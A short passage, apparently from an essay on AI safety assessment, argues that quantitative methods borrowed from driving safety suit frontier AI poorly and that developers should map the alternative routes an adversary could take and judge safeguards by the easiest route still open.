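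These objections are strongest against borrowing the driving field's numerical methods. Feakins and colleagues likewise expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. Developers can draw the chain from cause to harm without failure rates, but an opponent can switch to another route when one is blocked. Developers would therefore need to draw the alternative routes as well and judge the safeguards by the easiest route still open.
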